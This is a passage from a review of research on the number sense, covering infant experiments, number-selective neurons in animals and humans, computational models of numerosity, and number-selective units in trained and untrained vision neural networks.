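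Other experiments have found less of a boundary between small and large numbers. Coubart, Streri and colleagues (2015), in *Crossmodal Discrimination of 2 vs. 4 Objects across Touch and Vision*, note that infants failed to tell a small number from a large one in various studies but succeeded in some more recent ones. A 2025 study, *Crossing the Boundary*, found that ten-month-olds could tell two syllables from three and two from four. *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* reports that infants' brains responded similarly to changes between two and three items, four and eight, and four and twelve, with no separate response for small numbers.

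The item limit may therefore come from how infants track visible or hidden objects, not from their sense of number in general. That would fit the two-system account, but the limit should then appear only when infants are tracking objects. Adult subitizing alone is not enough to determine how many systems there are, because Cheyette and Piantadosi have shown how one system could produce it.

### Number or area?

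In most of the cracker experiments, more crackers also meant more food. When Feigenson and colleagues offered one huge cracker against two small ones that together had half its area, 12 of 16 infants chose the huge one. When the total areas were equal, only 6 of 16 chose the two crackers. Infants thus apparently chose by total amount, even though their choices showed a limit on the number of items. A researcher who saw only the experiments in which more crackers meant more food might conclude that the infants were comparing numbers.

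Xu and Spelke speculate that infants treat a few items as individuals, each with its own size, but treat many items as a collection, for which number is a natural property. That would explain why area strongly influences infants in experiments with small sets, even though they respond to number in large sets when the experimenter controls area.

Leibovich and colleagues (2017) extend this doubt to number judgments in general. They think these judgments may depend on area, density or contour length (the combined length of all the edges) rather than number. An experimenter can hold some of these constant but not all at once. If 16 dots have the same total area as 8, for example, each dot must be smaller. Barner notes that researchers with this view often propose a general system for magnitude instead of a dedicated number system.

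One reply is that infants are not especially good at perceiving the continuous quantities. In *Evidence against continuous variables driving numerical discrimination in infancy*, Starr and Brannon (2015) showed seven-month-olds two streams of pictures, one of which kept changing in contour length while number and area stayed the same. The infants noticed a threefold change but not a twofold one, whereas earlier studies with the same method had found infants at least as sensitive to changes in number. In related work with large sets, a threefold change in number held infants' attention as much as a tenfold change in surface area did. It would be odd for infants to work out number from quantities they perceive less precisely.

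Decarli, Piazza and Izard (2022), in *Are infants' preferences in the number change detection paradigm driven by sequence patterns?*, tested whether infants prefer the changing stream in this method simply because they like its rhythm, which is usually a regular alternation between two numbers. Infants still preferred the stream with changing numbers when its order was random, and they showed no preference between a regular alternation and a random order.

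The newborn experiments also help answer the surface-area objection, since sounds have no surface area. Izard and colleagues gave the sequences of 4 and 12 syllables the same total duration, and kept the size and density of the shapes the same in both kinds of picture. Infants therefore could not have succeeded by matching long sequences with large total areas, or short syllables with small shapes. However, the 12 syllables came faster, and the 12 shapes covered more of the picture. Infants could have produced the same results by matching fast sequences with full pictures, so a general sense of "more" could still explain the findings.

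Lorenzi and colleagues describe evidence from bees that supports the sceptics. Researchers used conventional methods to train bees to distinguish numbers, and the bees' behaviour seemed to show numerical ability. Further tests showed that the bees had relied on continuous quantities. Lorenzi and colleagues do not conclude that animals lack a sense of number, since many training studies took great care to exclude such cues.

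### Separating number from size and spacing

DeWind and colleagues (2015) developed a way to measure how much each quantity contributes to a choice, instead of trying to hold all of them constant. They describe every picture of dots by three properties that an experimenter can vary independently:

- **Number** is the count, n.
- **Size** is the area of one dot multiplied by the total area of all the dots. If each dot has area a, the total is n × a, so size is n × a².
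- **Spacing** is the area of the region that the dots occupy multiplied by the average area of that region available to each dot. If each dot has s, the region is n × s, so spacing is n × s².

For example, if eight dots each have an area of 2 square centimetres, their total area is 16 and their size is 8 × 2², or 32. To show 16 dots and keep the size at 32, the experimenter gives each dot an area of about 1.41, which makes the total area about 22.6. Doubling the number of dots therefore divides the area of each dot by about 1.4 and multiplies the total area by the same factor.

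The researcher shows an observer many pairs of pictures that vary in all three properties and fits a model to the choices:

P(choose the right-hand picture) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ log Rₙ + b₂ log Rₛ + b₃ log Rₚ),

where Rₙ, Rₛ and Rₚ are the ratios of the right-hand picture to the left-hand one in number, size and spacing, and b₀ is any bias towards one side. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ indicate what the observer relied on. An observer who uses only number will have a large b₁ and no weight on size or spacing. One who chooses the larger total area will give equal weight to number and size, because the logarithm of total area is half the logarithm of number plus half the logarithm of size. One who chooses the denser picture will have equal and opposite weights on number and spacing.

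DeWind and colleagues found that number had the largest influence on adults' choices, with smaller effects from size and spacing. Their method measures how much each feature affects choices, not only whether number does, so it can reveal mixtures that a simple control would miss. But it measures only behaviour, so a system that calculates number from area and dot size could get the same weights as one that detects number directly.

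### How well the infant findings hold up

Many of the infant experiments are very small. Wang and Kibbe point out that, with 16 infants making one choice each, 13 correct choices count as a success (p = 0.02) and 12 as a failure (p = 0.08). If each infant had a 75 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the group would make 13 or more correct choices only about 40 per cent of the time. In the original cracker paper, two of the control conditions that the researchers describe as successes had 12 correct choices out of 16. The evidence for the main contrast is stronger than for any one condition. Infants chose correctly in 52 of 64 trials with up to three crackers in a container, and in 27 of 60 with more.

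Wang and Kibbe combined 22 experiments on the item limit, with 367 infants aged 10 to 20 months. They used a Bayesian analysis because it can measure support for the absence of an effect, while an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. They found strong support that infants fail with four or more objects and moderate support that they succeed with three or fewer. This shows that the failures in those studies were unlikely to be accidents of small samples. But because they selected studies that had reported this kind of failure, their analysis does not show how often infants succeed in other tasks.

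Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?*, applied p-curve analysis to published studies of infants' ability to tell numbers apart. If a set of studies has found a real effect, very small p-values should be more common than values just under 0.05. If there is no effect and the studies were published only because they happened to reach significance, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. They found evidence of real effects for both small and large numbers, but the results for large numbers were less robust and came from studies with less statistical power. They called for larger replications.

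P-curve analysis requires the analyst to choose which p-values to include, because a paper usually reports many. Montoya, Kershaw and Jurgens (2024), in *The inconsistency of p-curve*, repeated published analyses with every possible selection and got inconsistent conclusions. They advise against using the method to decide whether evidence for an effect exists. Smyth and Ansari's result therefore only modestly supports the infant findings.

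Lrytas' *Daug kas nustebs* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, describes a study in which infants a few hours or days old distinguished 4 from 12 while researchers recorded their brain activity. The same pair of numbers gave one of the clearest results in 2009. Recent work has not yet provided the large replication that the field needs.

No multi-laboratory test of infants' number discrimination appears to exist yet, and a project on another topic shows why one would matter. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) brought many laboratories together to repeat a famous experiment in which infants seemed to prefer a character who helped another up a hill, and found evidence against the preference. That result is not direct evidence about number, and the number findings have support from several methods and from other species.

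### What an answer key could rely on

The signatures differ in how much weight they can bear. The grades below apply only to people and animals.

| Signature | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in comparing large sets depends on the ratio | Well established | Appears in many species and age groups, though infant studies are small |
| Distance and size effects | Well established | Both follow from the ratio effect, so they add little independent evidence |
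| Adults identify up to about four items almost without error | Well established | Robust in clear displays, but the range shrinks with short exposure |
| Infants lose track of more than three hidden objects | Fairly well established | Strong support in Wang and Kibbe's analysis, but no such limit for syllables |
| Newborns match numbers of sounds and shapes | Tentative | Clear results from small samples, but a general sense of "more" might explain them |
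| Observers respond to number itself | Disputed | Good evidence in controlled studies, but bees passed conventional tests by using other cues |
| Small and large numbers depend on separate systems | Disputed | Infant failures favour two systems, but one system can explain the adult pattern |

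## How do brains compute number, and how much of that is settled?

Behavioural evidence fits several mechanisms for judging number, and recordings from brain cells might narrow the choice. Neuroscientists place electrodes in the brains of monkeys, birds and human patients and measure how fast individual cells fire while the subject looks at dots. They have found many cells whose firing depends on the number of dots, but they have not traced the circuit that produces this firing.

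### Cells with a preferred number

A *number neuron* is a brain cell that fires most for a particular number of items and progressively less for numbers further from it. A cell that fires most for three items fires less for two and four, and less still for one and five. Its tuning curve, a graph of its firing against number, is bell-shaped. Early studies found these cells in monkeys trained to match pictures by number, so the training itself might have created them.

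Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*, tested two rhesus monkeys that had never learned a number task. The monkeys saw between one and five coloured dots, then a second picture, and had to release a bar if the colours matched. They were right on at least 98 per cent of trials. When the researchers later added black dots to test whether the monkeys also matched by number, they performed at chance. Even so, about as many cells responded to the number of dots as to their colour. The researchers recorded from the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), at the bottom of a fold in the parietal cortex, and the prefrontal cortex (PFC), behind the forehead. Equalising the total area and density of the dots did not affect most of the number cells.

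Training does change some of these cells. After the same monkeys later learned to match by number, more PFC cells responded to number than before, and their tuning curves became narrower (Nieder, 2025, *Neuronal mechanisms enhancing selectivity of the innate number sense via learning*). The cells in VIP did not improve.

Researchers have also found number neurons in crows and chicks, and Lorenzi and colleagues report that crows have them without any training on number. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, and Kobylkov et al. (2023), in *Neural coding of numerousness*, think the cells probably evolved separately in the two groups. They suggest that this code has computational advantages, so even distantly related brains might process number in similar steps. If so, a similar code might turn up in other systems that handle number. But birds and mammals are known to share only the code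 at the end of the process, and different steps could produce it.

Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, recorded 585 cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region better known for its role in memory, while nine neurosurgical patients did simple sums. A classifier trained on the firing of the number-selective cells identified which of five numbers of dots a patient had seen 66 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance, and most of its errors were between neighbouring numbers. Far fewer cells responded to particular written digits, and these were mostly not the cells that responded to particular numbers of dots.

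Some of the evidence for bell-shaped tuning is weaker than it looks. If researchers label each cell by the number that made it fire most, its "preferred number", and then average the cells with the same label, the average will peak at that number even if the firing was random. Kutter and colleagues therefore compared their curves with random ones, and found that only real firing fell off progressively with distance from the preferred number. They also found a correlation of 0.83 between cells' preferred numbers in different parts of the data.

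Cells that prefer the smallest or largest number tested are also ambiguous. If the pictures show one to five dots, a cell that simply fires more as dots are added will appear to prefer five, and a cell that fires less will appear to prefer one. One was by far the most common preferred number in Viswanathan and Nieder's monkeys, and five was the most common in the patients. Viswanathan and Nieder reply that the firing of their "one" cells dropped too steeply to distinguish between larger numbers. They also found bell-shaped tuning in the VIP cells that preferred two, three or four, which are the strongest evidence because they avoid this ambiguity.

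The shape of the tuning curves fits Weber's law. *The Calculating Brain*, a review (Nieder, 2025), reports that the curves get wider as the preferred number increases and that a logarithmic scale describes them better than a linear one. For example, a cell that prefers four might fire half as much for two and for eight. Its curve would be lopsided on a linear scale, since two is closer to four than eight is, but symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, because both differ from four by a factor of two. The recordings therefore agree with Park and Starns, who favoured a logarithmic scale from response times.

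### Cells that rise or fall with number

Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found a different kind of response in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which lies in the same fold as VIP. They recorded 57 LIP cells in two monkeys that only had to look at a target on one side of a screen. On the other side, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots appeared, and the number of dots predicted the size of the reward. Fourteen cells fired more as the number increased, and 17 fired less. This is a *summation code*, in which activity rises or falls steadily with number, without peaking at a particular number.

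Changing which numbers signalled the larger reward did not affect the cells' responses to a given number. In the cells tested most thoroughly for this, total area, dot size and density did not explain the responses either. But the researchers acknowledge another possible reason why some cells fired less as dots were added. LIP helps to plan eye movements, and the monkey could look at any of the dots, so its intention to look at any one of them might weaken as the number of dots increases.

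| Subjects | Region | Dots shown | Cells responding to number | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys never trained on number | VIP | 1 to 5 | 13% | Peak at one number |
| The same monkeys | PFC | 1 to 5 | 14% | Peak at one number |
| Monkeys trained on number, earlier studies | VIP | Varied | 14% | Peak at one number |
| Monkeys trained on number, earlier studies | PFC | Varied | About 30% | Peak at one number |
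| Patients doing sums | Medial temporal lobe | 1 to 5 | 16% | Peak at one number |
| Monkeys for whom number signalled reward | LIP | 2 to 32 | 61% | Steady rise or fall |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because Roitman and colleagues used a looser statistical threshold and placed the dots inside each cell's *receptive field*, the part of the scene to which it responds. An earlier study by another group found that only 10 of 77 LIP cells responded to number, and that those cells had preferred numbers. In that study, the dots appeared near the centre of gaze, while most LIP cells respond to the edges of the scene.

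In another review, *Numerosity coding in the brain*, Nieder (2025) counts about 30 single-cell studies, across several species, that found cells with preferred numbers. Only Roitman and colleagues found responses that rose or fell steadily with number. The imbalance may partly reflect differences in method, since Roitman and colleagues positioned the dots to suit each cell and used more than six times as many dots as earlier studies. Even so, the single-cell evidence for a summation code in the brain comes from a few dozen cells in two monkeys.

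### Small numbers, large numbers and the early visual system

Most of these studies used no more than five dots, barely beyond the subitizing range. *Nerve cells can detect small numbers of things better than large numbers* (University of Bonn, 2023) describes a later study by Kutter and colleagues that also used larger numbers. In that study, 17 patients saw dots for half a second and said whether the number of dots was odd or even. Their errors showed the usual change at around four. Cells that fired most for a larger number, such as seven, also fired for six and eight, while cells that fired most for a small number were more selective.

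The researchers propose that when the cells for three fire, they inhibit the cells for two and four, and that the cells for larger numbers lack this mechanism. The electrodes measure selectivity directly, but inhibition is harder to establish because firing rates alone do not show which cell is silencing which. The result favours the view that small and large numbers depend on different processes. It doesn't rule out the single system that Cheyette and Piantadosi proposed, since that system would also represent small numbers more precisely.

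Brain imaging can cover larger numbers and the whole brain at once, but it measures blood flow, which reflects the combined activity of many cells. In a 2025 study, *Distinct neural representational geometries of numerosity in early visual and association regions*, Karami, Castaldi and colleagues scanned 31 adults looking at 6, 10, 17 or 29 dots. They varied dot size and the area over which the dots were spread, and measured how well number explained the pattern of activity after accounting for the other quantities. Number explained some of the pattern even in early visual areas, which receive signals from the eyes first, although the dots' spread explained more there. Number's contribution grew in later areas, including some outside the parietal cortex.

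The researchers then made a map for each brain region, on which two pictures lie close together if they produced similar activity. In early visual areas, the four numbers lay roughly along a straight line. In parietal areas, the line was bent, with the middle numbers displaced to one side. One explanation is that early areas use a summation code and parietal areas have cells with preferred numbers. Another is that parietal areas also register whether a number is at the end of the range or in the middle. Karami and colleagues simulated the first explanation. A summation code gave a straight line and narrow tuning curves gave a bent one, but the bend did not appear when the curves were as wide as earlier measurements suggest. The shape of the map therefore doesn't settle which code the cells use.

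Early visual areas may not represent number at all. Nieder describes an imaging study by Paul and colleagues that found activity in the first visual area, V1, followed spatial frequency more closely than number. Spatial frequency is how finely light and dark alternate across an image, and adding dots usually changes it. In another experiment, people underestimated the number of dots in a picture after looking at plain striped patterns, which contain nothing to count. Each V1 cell also responds to only a small patch of the scene, called its receptive field, so no single cell there can take in all the dots. But cells in VIP and PFC can be selective for number even when the dots lie outside their receptive fields. Somewhere between these areas the brain turns a pattern of contrast into a number, and how it does so is the central question about the mechanism.

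### How three models get from four dots to "four"

Theorists have proposed several answers and built working models of them. The numerical examples below are simplified and do not use the models' actual settings.

*Development of Elementary Numerical Abilities* (Dehaene and Changeux, 1993) describes a model that first removes differences in size. If four dots have widths of 1, 1, 2 and 3, their areas are in the proportions 1, 1, 4 and 9, so a system that added up area would get 15. The model has detectors for several sizes at each location. The detector that best fits a dot suppresses its neighbours, so every dot produces the same amount of activity, which we can call 1.

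Summation units then add the activity from all locations at once and get 4. Each unit has its own threshold. If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, a total of 4 switches on the first four units. The fourth summation unit excites the detector for "four" and the fifth inhibits it, so the detector is active only when the total lies between 3.5 and 4.5. If noise raises the total to 4.6, the fifth unit switches on and the model outputs "five".

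Verguts and Fias (2004), in *Representation of Number in Animals and Humans*, left out the first step. In their input, an object of any size switches on one unit at its location, so four dots activate four units. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, point out that this avoids the problem of correcting for size. Verguts and Fias designed the layers but let training set the connections between them. The output units had preferred numbers, and the middle-layer units developed a summation code.

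Simple arithmetic shows how one code can produce the other. Suppose three middle units have thresholds of two, four and six dots, and each unit's activity is the number of dots above its threshold. For four dots, their activities are 2, 0 and 0. An output unit adds the first activity, subtracts twice the second and adds the third, which gives 2. The result is 1 for three or five dots and 0 for two or six, so the output unit's preferred number is four. If the thresholds are four, eight and twelve instead, its preferred number is eight and its response curve is twice as wide, as in the recordings.

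The cells in LIP and those in VIP could thus belong to two stages of one process, as Roitman and colleagues suggest. Lorenzi and colleagues cite an imaging study that found signs of three stages in successive regions from the back of the brain towards the parietal lobe: a map of locations, a summation code and a code with preferred numbers.

Park and Huber (2022) proposed a model without number detectors or training, in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*. It starts with filters of several sizes that respond when a small central area differs in brightness from its surroundings, as many cells early in the visual system do. The model then divides each filter's response by the activity around it:

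normalised response = r / (c + P),

where r is the filter's own response, P is the combined response of the filters in its neighbourhood, including itself, and c is a constant. Suppose that the filters on a small dot have a combined response of 10, those on a large dot have 40, c is 1, and the dots are too far apart to affect one another. Before the division, four small dots give a total of 40 and four large ones give 160. After it, each small dot contributes 10/11 and each large one 40/41, so the totals are 3.64 and 3.90. A fourfold difference due to size has shrunk to 7 per cent, and the total now depends mainly on how many dots there are.

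This model also predicts errors. If two small dots are close enough to share a neighbourhood completely, together they contribute 20/21, or 0.95, instead of 1.82. Park and Huber used such interactions to explain illusions in which people misjudge the number of dots. Their model's final output is a total that rises with number, so it would need a further stage to produce cells with preferred numbers.

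Zorzi and Testolin describe another way to correct for size. In the networks they discuss, later units add up the activity of many small filters, then adjust the sum using a separate signal for the total area of the dots. All these models can give the same answer for the same image, but interfering with them would have different effects. Artificially raising the total-area signal should change the answer in Zorzi and Testolin's version, whereas Dehaene and Changeux's model has no such signal.

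Recordings so far help rule out only some possibilities. In an older proposal, Meck and Church's mode-control model, an internal counter receives a fixed number of pulses for each item in turn, so larger numbers should take longer to register. Roitman and colleagues found that responses to large and small numbers separated at about the same time, which suggests that the recorded cells take in all the dots at once.

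Weber's law further constrains the models, because simply adding up the dots does not produce it. If each dot contributes 1 plus some independent noise, the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number, so it is twice as large for 16 dots as for four. Weber's law on a linear scale requires it to be four times as large. Noise shared by all the dots, such as a general fluctuation in how strongly the cells respond, does grow in proportion to number. A logarithmic scale with constant noise would also produce Weber's law. A complete account of the mechanism has to include the source of the noise as well as how the dots are added, and tuning curves alone don't reveal that source.

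### Do number neurons do the work?

A cell can respond to number without contributing to the animal's judgement, much as some transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip merely tracked brightness. Some evidence links number neurons to behaviour. Lorenzi and colleagues report that cells in the prefrontal cortex fire less for their preferred number when the monkey makes a mistake. However, a lapse of attention could cause both the weaker firing and the mistake.

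In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017) used a drug to temporarily silence cells in one of two parietal areas, VIP or LIP, on one side of the brain in two monkeys. In one task the monkeys chose the picture with more red dots, and in the other the picture whose dots were a redder shade. If these areas specialise in number, silencing them should impair the number task more.

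It did not. Silencing VIP had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it slowed responses in both tasks when the pictures were on the side of the visual field opposite the injection. Silencing LIP slowed responses and reduced accuracy. In the second half of each session, when the effect was strongest, accuracy for pictures on that side fell from 86 to 81 per cent. If anything, silencing LIP impaired colour judgements more than number judgements, since the monkeys' accuracy advantage on the colour task over the number task shrank from five percentage points to one.

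Number neurons may still matter despite these results. The areas might be needed for comparing quantities of any kind, including degrees of redness, or for directing attention. DeWind and colleagues note that they had no third task that the drug left intact, so it is hard to say what kind of impairment it caused. In the number task, the two pictures in a pair always contained the same total number of dots, so the one with more red dots also had the higher proportion of red. The monkeys could have judged the proportion instead of the number.

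Other causal evidence points the other way. When researchers silenced another parietal region, monkeys could no longer repeat a movement the correct number of times, although they could still move normally. Lorenzi and colleagues regard that experiment as evidence that number neurons matter for behaviour, but the monkeys had to keep track of their own movements, which may not use the same circuit as seeing how many dots are in a picture. In people, damage to the parietal cortex can impair calculation, but such injuries are large and calculation requires much more than perceiving number.

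According to the blog Neurobriefs (2026), Machts and Nieder found that correct judgements of quantity depended on well-timed communication between parietal and frontal regions. If their evidence is only that timing and accuracy vary together, it has the same limitation as the recordings from trials with mistakes.

### What is known about the circuit

The best evidence about the wiring concerns how cells sharpen their tuning. Nieder describes recordings from pairs of neighbouring cells in monkeys, one inhibitory and one an excitatory cell that sends signals to other regions. In connected pairs, the two cells had opposite tuning, and when the inhibitory cell fired, its partner was less likely to fire. Researchers found the same arrangement in crows. This inhibition could narrow a cell's tuning curve by suppressing its response to numbers other than the one it responds to most. But it acts on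 cells that already respond to number, so it doesn't explain how the brain corrects for size and adds up the dots.

The evidence is therefore stronger for how brains represent number than for how they compute it. It is well documented in several species that some cells have preferred numbers and that their tuning is broader for larger numbers. A summation code plausibly comes before these cells, but there is little single-cell evidence for it. It is unknown which operation removes the effects of size and spacing, and the main attempt to silence the parietal number areas found no effect specific to number. An answer key based on the brain could list the likely form of a number representation, but it would have to list several rival possibilities for the steps that produce it.

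In a model built by hand, such as a program that follows the first example above, we know which units correct for size, which add up the dots and which detect "four", because someone designed them to do so. We also know that removing the size correction would change the total for the image in that example from 4 to 15. Because we know how such a model works, we can use it to test interpretability methods, whether or not any brain works the same way.

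## How does number come to be represented in vision networks?

Dehaene and Changeux's model responds to number because they designed it to. Other researchers have searched for units that respond to number in networks with no built-in mechanism for it, some trained on images and others untrained. They usually find such units, but they disagree about how those units encode number.

### Learning to reproduce images

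In 2012, Stoianov and Zorzi trained a generative network, which learns to reproduce its input instead of classifying it. Lorenzi and colleagues report that the training set consisted of 51,200 black-and-white images of up to 32 objects. The network received no labels or other feedback about number. Stoianov and Zorzi expected it to represent number anyway, because number is one of the main ways such images differ, and capturing those differences helps the network reproduce the images better.

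In Zorzi and Testolin's summary of the results, the activity of some units in the deepest layer rose or fell steadily with number and depended little on properties such as area. This is a summation code, like the one Roitman and colleagues found in monkeys. Judgements based on this activity followed Weber's law and were about as precise as those of human adults.

In their own simulations, Zorzi and Testolin measured how much of this ability depends on learning. Their network had two layers between the image and the answer. The first contained fixed filters that respond to small spots lighter or darker than their surroundings, as cells early in the visual system do. The second started with random connections, which the network then adjusted by learning to reproduce images. A final layer, trained with feedback, judged which of two images contained more objects.

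Before the second layer was trained, the network's Weber fraction was already about 0.35. Training reduced it to 0.20, which by the standard formula would raise accuracy at comparing 10 with 15 objects from 79 to 92 per cent. With the second layer untrained, the network could still compare the easier pairs when the final layer had only 184 pairs of images to learn from.

However, the untrained network relied heavily on quantities other than number. Zorzi and Testolin tested it on congruent pairs, in which the image with more objects also had the larger total area, longer contours and larger items, and on incongruent pairs, in which that image was lower on all three measures. When one image had twice as many objects as the other, the untrained network was right on 99 per cent of congruent pairs but only 65 per cent of incongruent ones. After learning, the figures were 97 and 96 per cent, so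 learning mainly helped the network separate number from these other quantities.

They also searched the second layer for number units in two ways. First, they used a regression to estimate how strongly each unit's activity depended on number and on total area. They found 23 units that followed number and not area before learning, and 62 afterwards. Most of the increase came from units whose activity fell as number rose. This method can detect only steady rises and falls. The second method, borrowed from Viswanathan and Nieder's work on monkeys, makes no assumption about the shape of the response and labels each unit by its preferred number. With it they found 108 units before learning and 135 afterwards, and the units' averaged response curves looked like those of number neurons in monkeys.

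A single layer can thus seem to use either code, depending on the analysis. Zorzi and Testolin acknowledge that the activity of units labelled with the smallest or largest number may simply fall or rise as number increases, so the two methods may be finding some of the same units.

### Learning to name objects

These experiments used only pictures of sets, which might encourage a network to represent number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) instead trained a network to name the main object in each of 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. The network chose the right name out of 1,000 for 49.9 per cent of new photographs.

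Nasr and colleagues studied a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every location in an image and passes the results to further layers of filters. They removed the part that names the object and examined the last layer of filters. This layer has 768 filters, each applied at 49 locations, which makes 37,632 units.

They showed the network 336 images of dots. The images covered 16 numbers (one, and the even numbers from 2 to 30), with seven images of each number in each of three sets:

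- **Standard set.** Every dot has a radius of about 7 pixels. One dot therefore covers about 150 pixels and 30 dots cover about 4,600, so total area increases with number.
- **Area and density set.** The dots always cover 1,200 pixels in total, and the average distance between them stays roughly constant. A single dot covers all 1,200 pixels, while each of 30 dots covers only 40.
- **Shape and convex hull set.** The items are a mixture of circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles. The convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make around all the items, is a pentagon with the same perimeter for every number above four.

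No single set controls for everything, but together the three sets separate number from several other properties. A unit that responds to total area will respond more to larger numbers in the standard set and equally to all numbers in the area and density set. A unit that responds to large dots will respond equally to all numbers in the standard set and less to larger numbers in the area and density set. A unit that responds to number itself should have the same response curve in all three sets.

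Nasr and colleagues checked for this with a two-way analysis of variance, which treats a unit's response to an image as a sum:

response = μ + αₙ + βₛ + γₙₛ + ε.

Here μ is the unit's average response, αₙ is the effect of the number n, βₛ is the effect of the stimulus set s, γₙₛ is the interaction (any change in the effect of number from one set to another) and ε is the remaining variation. They counted a unit as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) but the set and the interaction did not. The unit that responds to total area should fail this test because its curve rises in one set and is flat in another, which is an interaction. Later researchers have criticised the test, which requires only that no effect of set is detected. That is weaker than showing that there is none.

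Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) passed. Most of these preferred small numbers, with 1,110 preferring one and 826 preferring two. Only 19 preferred 22, but 133 preferred 30, the largest number tested.

The averaged tuning curves resembled those of number neurons. On a linear scale, the curves for larger numbers were wider, and each curve fell more steeply towards smaller numbers than towards larger ones. To find a scale on which the curves were symmetrical, Nasr and colleagues fitted a symmetrical bell curve to them on a linear scale and on three compressed scales (square root, cube root and logarithm). All three compressed scales fitted better than the linear one, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore supports a compressed scale but does not show that it is logarithmic.

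Summation units made up only 0.5 per cent of the layer, and removing them from that layer and the two before it hardly changed the tuning of the other units. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a network can develop number detectors without summation units.

That conclusion depends on how the researchers defined a summation unit. It had to pass the number-selectivity test, prefer one or 30, and have a tuning curve for which a straight line explained more than half of the variation. The layer had 1,243 units that preferred one or 30, but only about 190 of them met the straight-line condition. Some of the others may be genuine detectors for one, with a steep drop in activity between one and two dots. But a unit whose activity falls quickly and then levels off would also fail that condition, even though it never rises to a peak between two numbers. A unit whose activity rises with number but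 is also affected by dot size would fail the number-selectivity test, so it would have stayed in place when the researchers removed the summation units.

### Can the network use these units?

A network trained to classify objects has no output for number, so Nasr and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a small second network to detect whether two images contained the same number of dots. The second network's only input was the activity of the number-selective units. When the numbers differed, the second image had 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many dots as the first. On new images, the small network was right 81 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent. Removing the summation units reduced its accuracy to 77 per cent, but some drop was inevitable because those units were part of the input.

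The mistakes showed the distance and size effects. On error trials, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91 per cent of its level on correct trials, a drop similar to the one in monkeys.

The second network is in effect a probe, so its accuracy does not show that the original network uses these units to name objects. The units' weaker response on error trials doesn't show this either, since their activity is the second network's only input and it will tend to make errors when that activity is unusual.

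*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, from the same research programme, reports that about 10 per cent of the units in the top layers of such a network were selective for number, including some that responded most strongly to an image with no dots.

*Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* reports a different result for AlexNet, an image-recognition network also trained on ImageNet. The researchers tested it with mosaics made of one to seven smaller pictures. The overall activity of its 1,000 output units, one for each type of object, increased with the number of pictures, so anyone who examined only this total would have described a summation code. The result is compatible with that of Nasr and colleagues, who studied an earlier stage of a different network and classified units one by one.

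### Number units without training

Training on photographs is also unnecessary for number-selective units to arise. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of the filters within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. Shuffling keeps the individual values but destroys the patterns that training had produced. They then showed the network images of 1 to 30 dots, again in three sets, and applied the same kind of analysis of variance.

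In the last convolutional layer, 9.58 per cent of units were number-selective. Nasr and colleagues found almost the same share, 9.6 per cent, after training, but the networks differed, so the match may be a coincidence. The tuning curves again widened as the preferred number increased.

Shuffled weights keep the range of values that training gave them, so one could object that the network was not completely untrained. In the group's full paper, Kim and colleagues (2021) addressed this objection by using networks with randomly initialised weights. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) reports that number-selective units appeared in these too. A classifier could use their activity to compare two numbers even when total area or dot size pointed to the wrong answer.

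Jang and colleagues propose that these units get their preferred numbers by combining signals from an earlier layer, where some units respond more as dots are added and others respond less. The table shows one invented unit of each kind. The rising unit's response levels off at large numbers, and the falling unit's response stays high at first and then drops.

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
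|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Falling unit | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum with equal weights | 8 | 12 | **14** | 12 | 8 |
| Sum with falling unit weighted 4 times | 32 | **36** | 35 | 24 | 8 |
| Sum with rising unit weighted 4 times | 8 | 24 | 35 | **36** | 32 |

With equal weights, a later unit that adds the two signals responds most to four dots. Giving the falling unit more weight moves the peak to two, and giving the rising unit more weight moves it to eight. This works only if the curves bend, because the sum of two straight lines is also a straight line, which always peaks at one end of the range.

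An untrained network's weights are random, so later units combine the signals in different proportions and prefer different numbers. Jang and colleagues simulated random combinations of rising and falling curves and, for each number they tested, obtained units that preferred it. They then checked the connections in the shuffled AlexNet and found, as predicted, that units preferring small numbers received strong input from falling units, and units preferring large numbers from rising ones.

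This claim about mechanism is more specific than tuning curves alone can support, because it predicts which connections should be strong. It resembles Verguts and Fias's model, in which a summation code comes before preferred numbers, except that here nothing has to be learned. It seems to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that summation units are unnecessary. Both could be right if the earlier units' responses rise or fall with number but also depend on the size or arrangement of the dots, since Nasr and colleagues would not have counted such units as summation units. A complete account would also have to explain how the earlier units come to respond to number and how the network reduces the effect of dot size.

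These units are the reason that studies of number, like Heap and colleagues' study of language models, need an untrained network as a baseline.

### Networks trained to count

In *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give the exact number of items in an image, from one to five. The items in each image were copies of a single letter on a noisy grey background. The training images used the letters B, C, D and E, and the hardest test used new letters (F, G, H and J) at new brightness levels.

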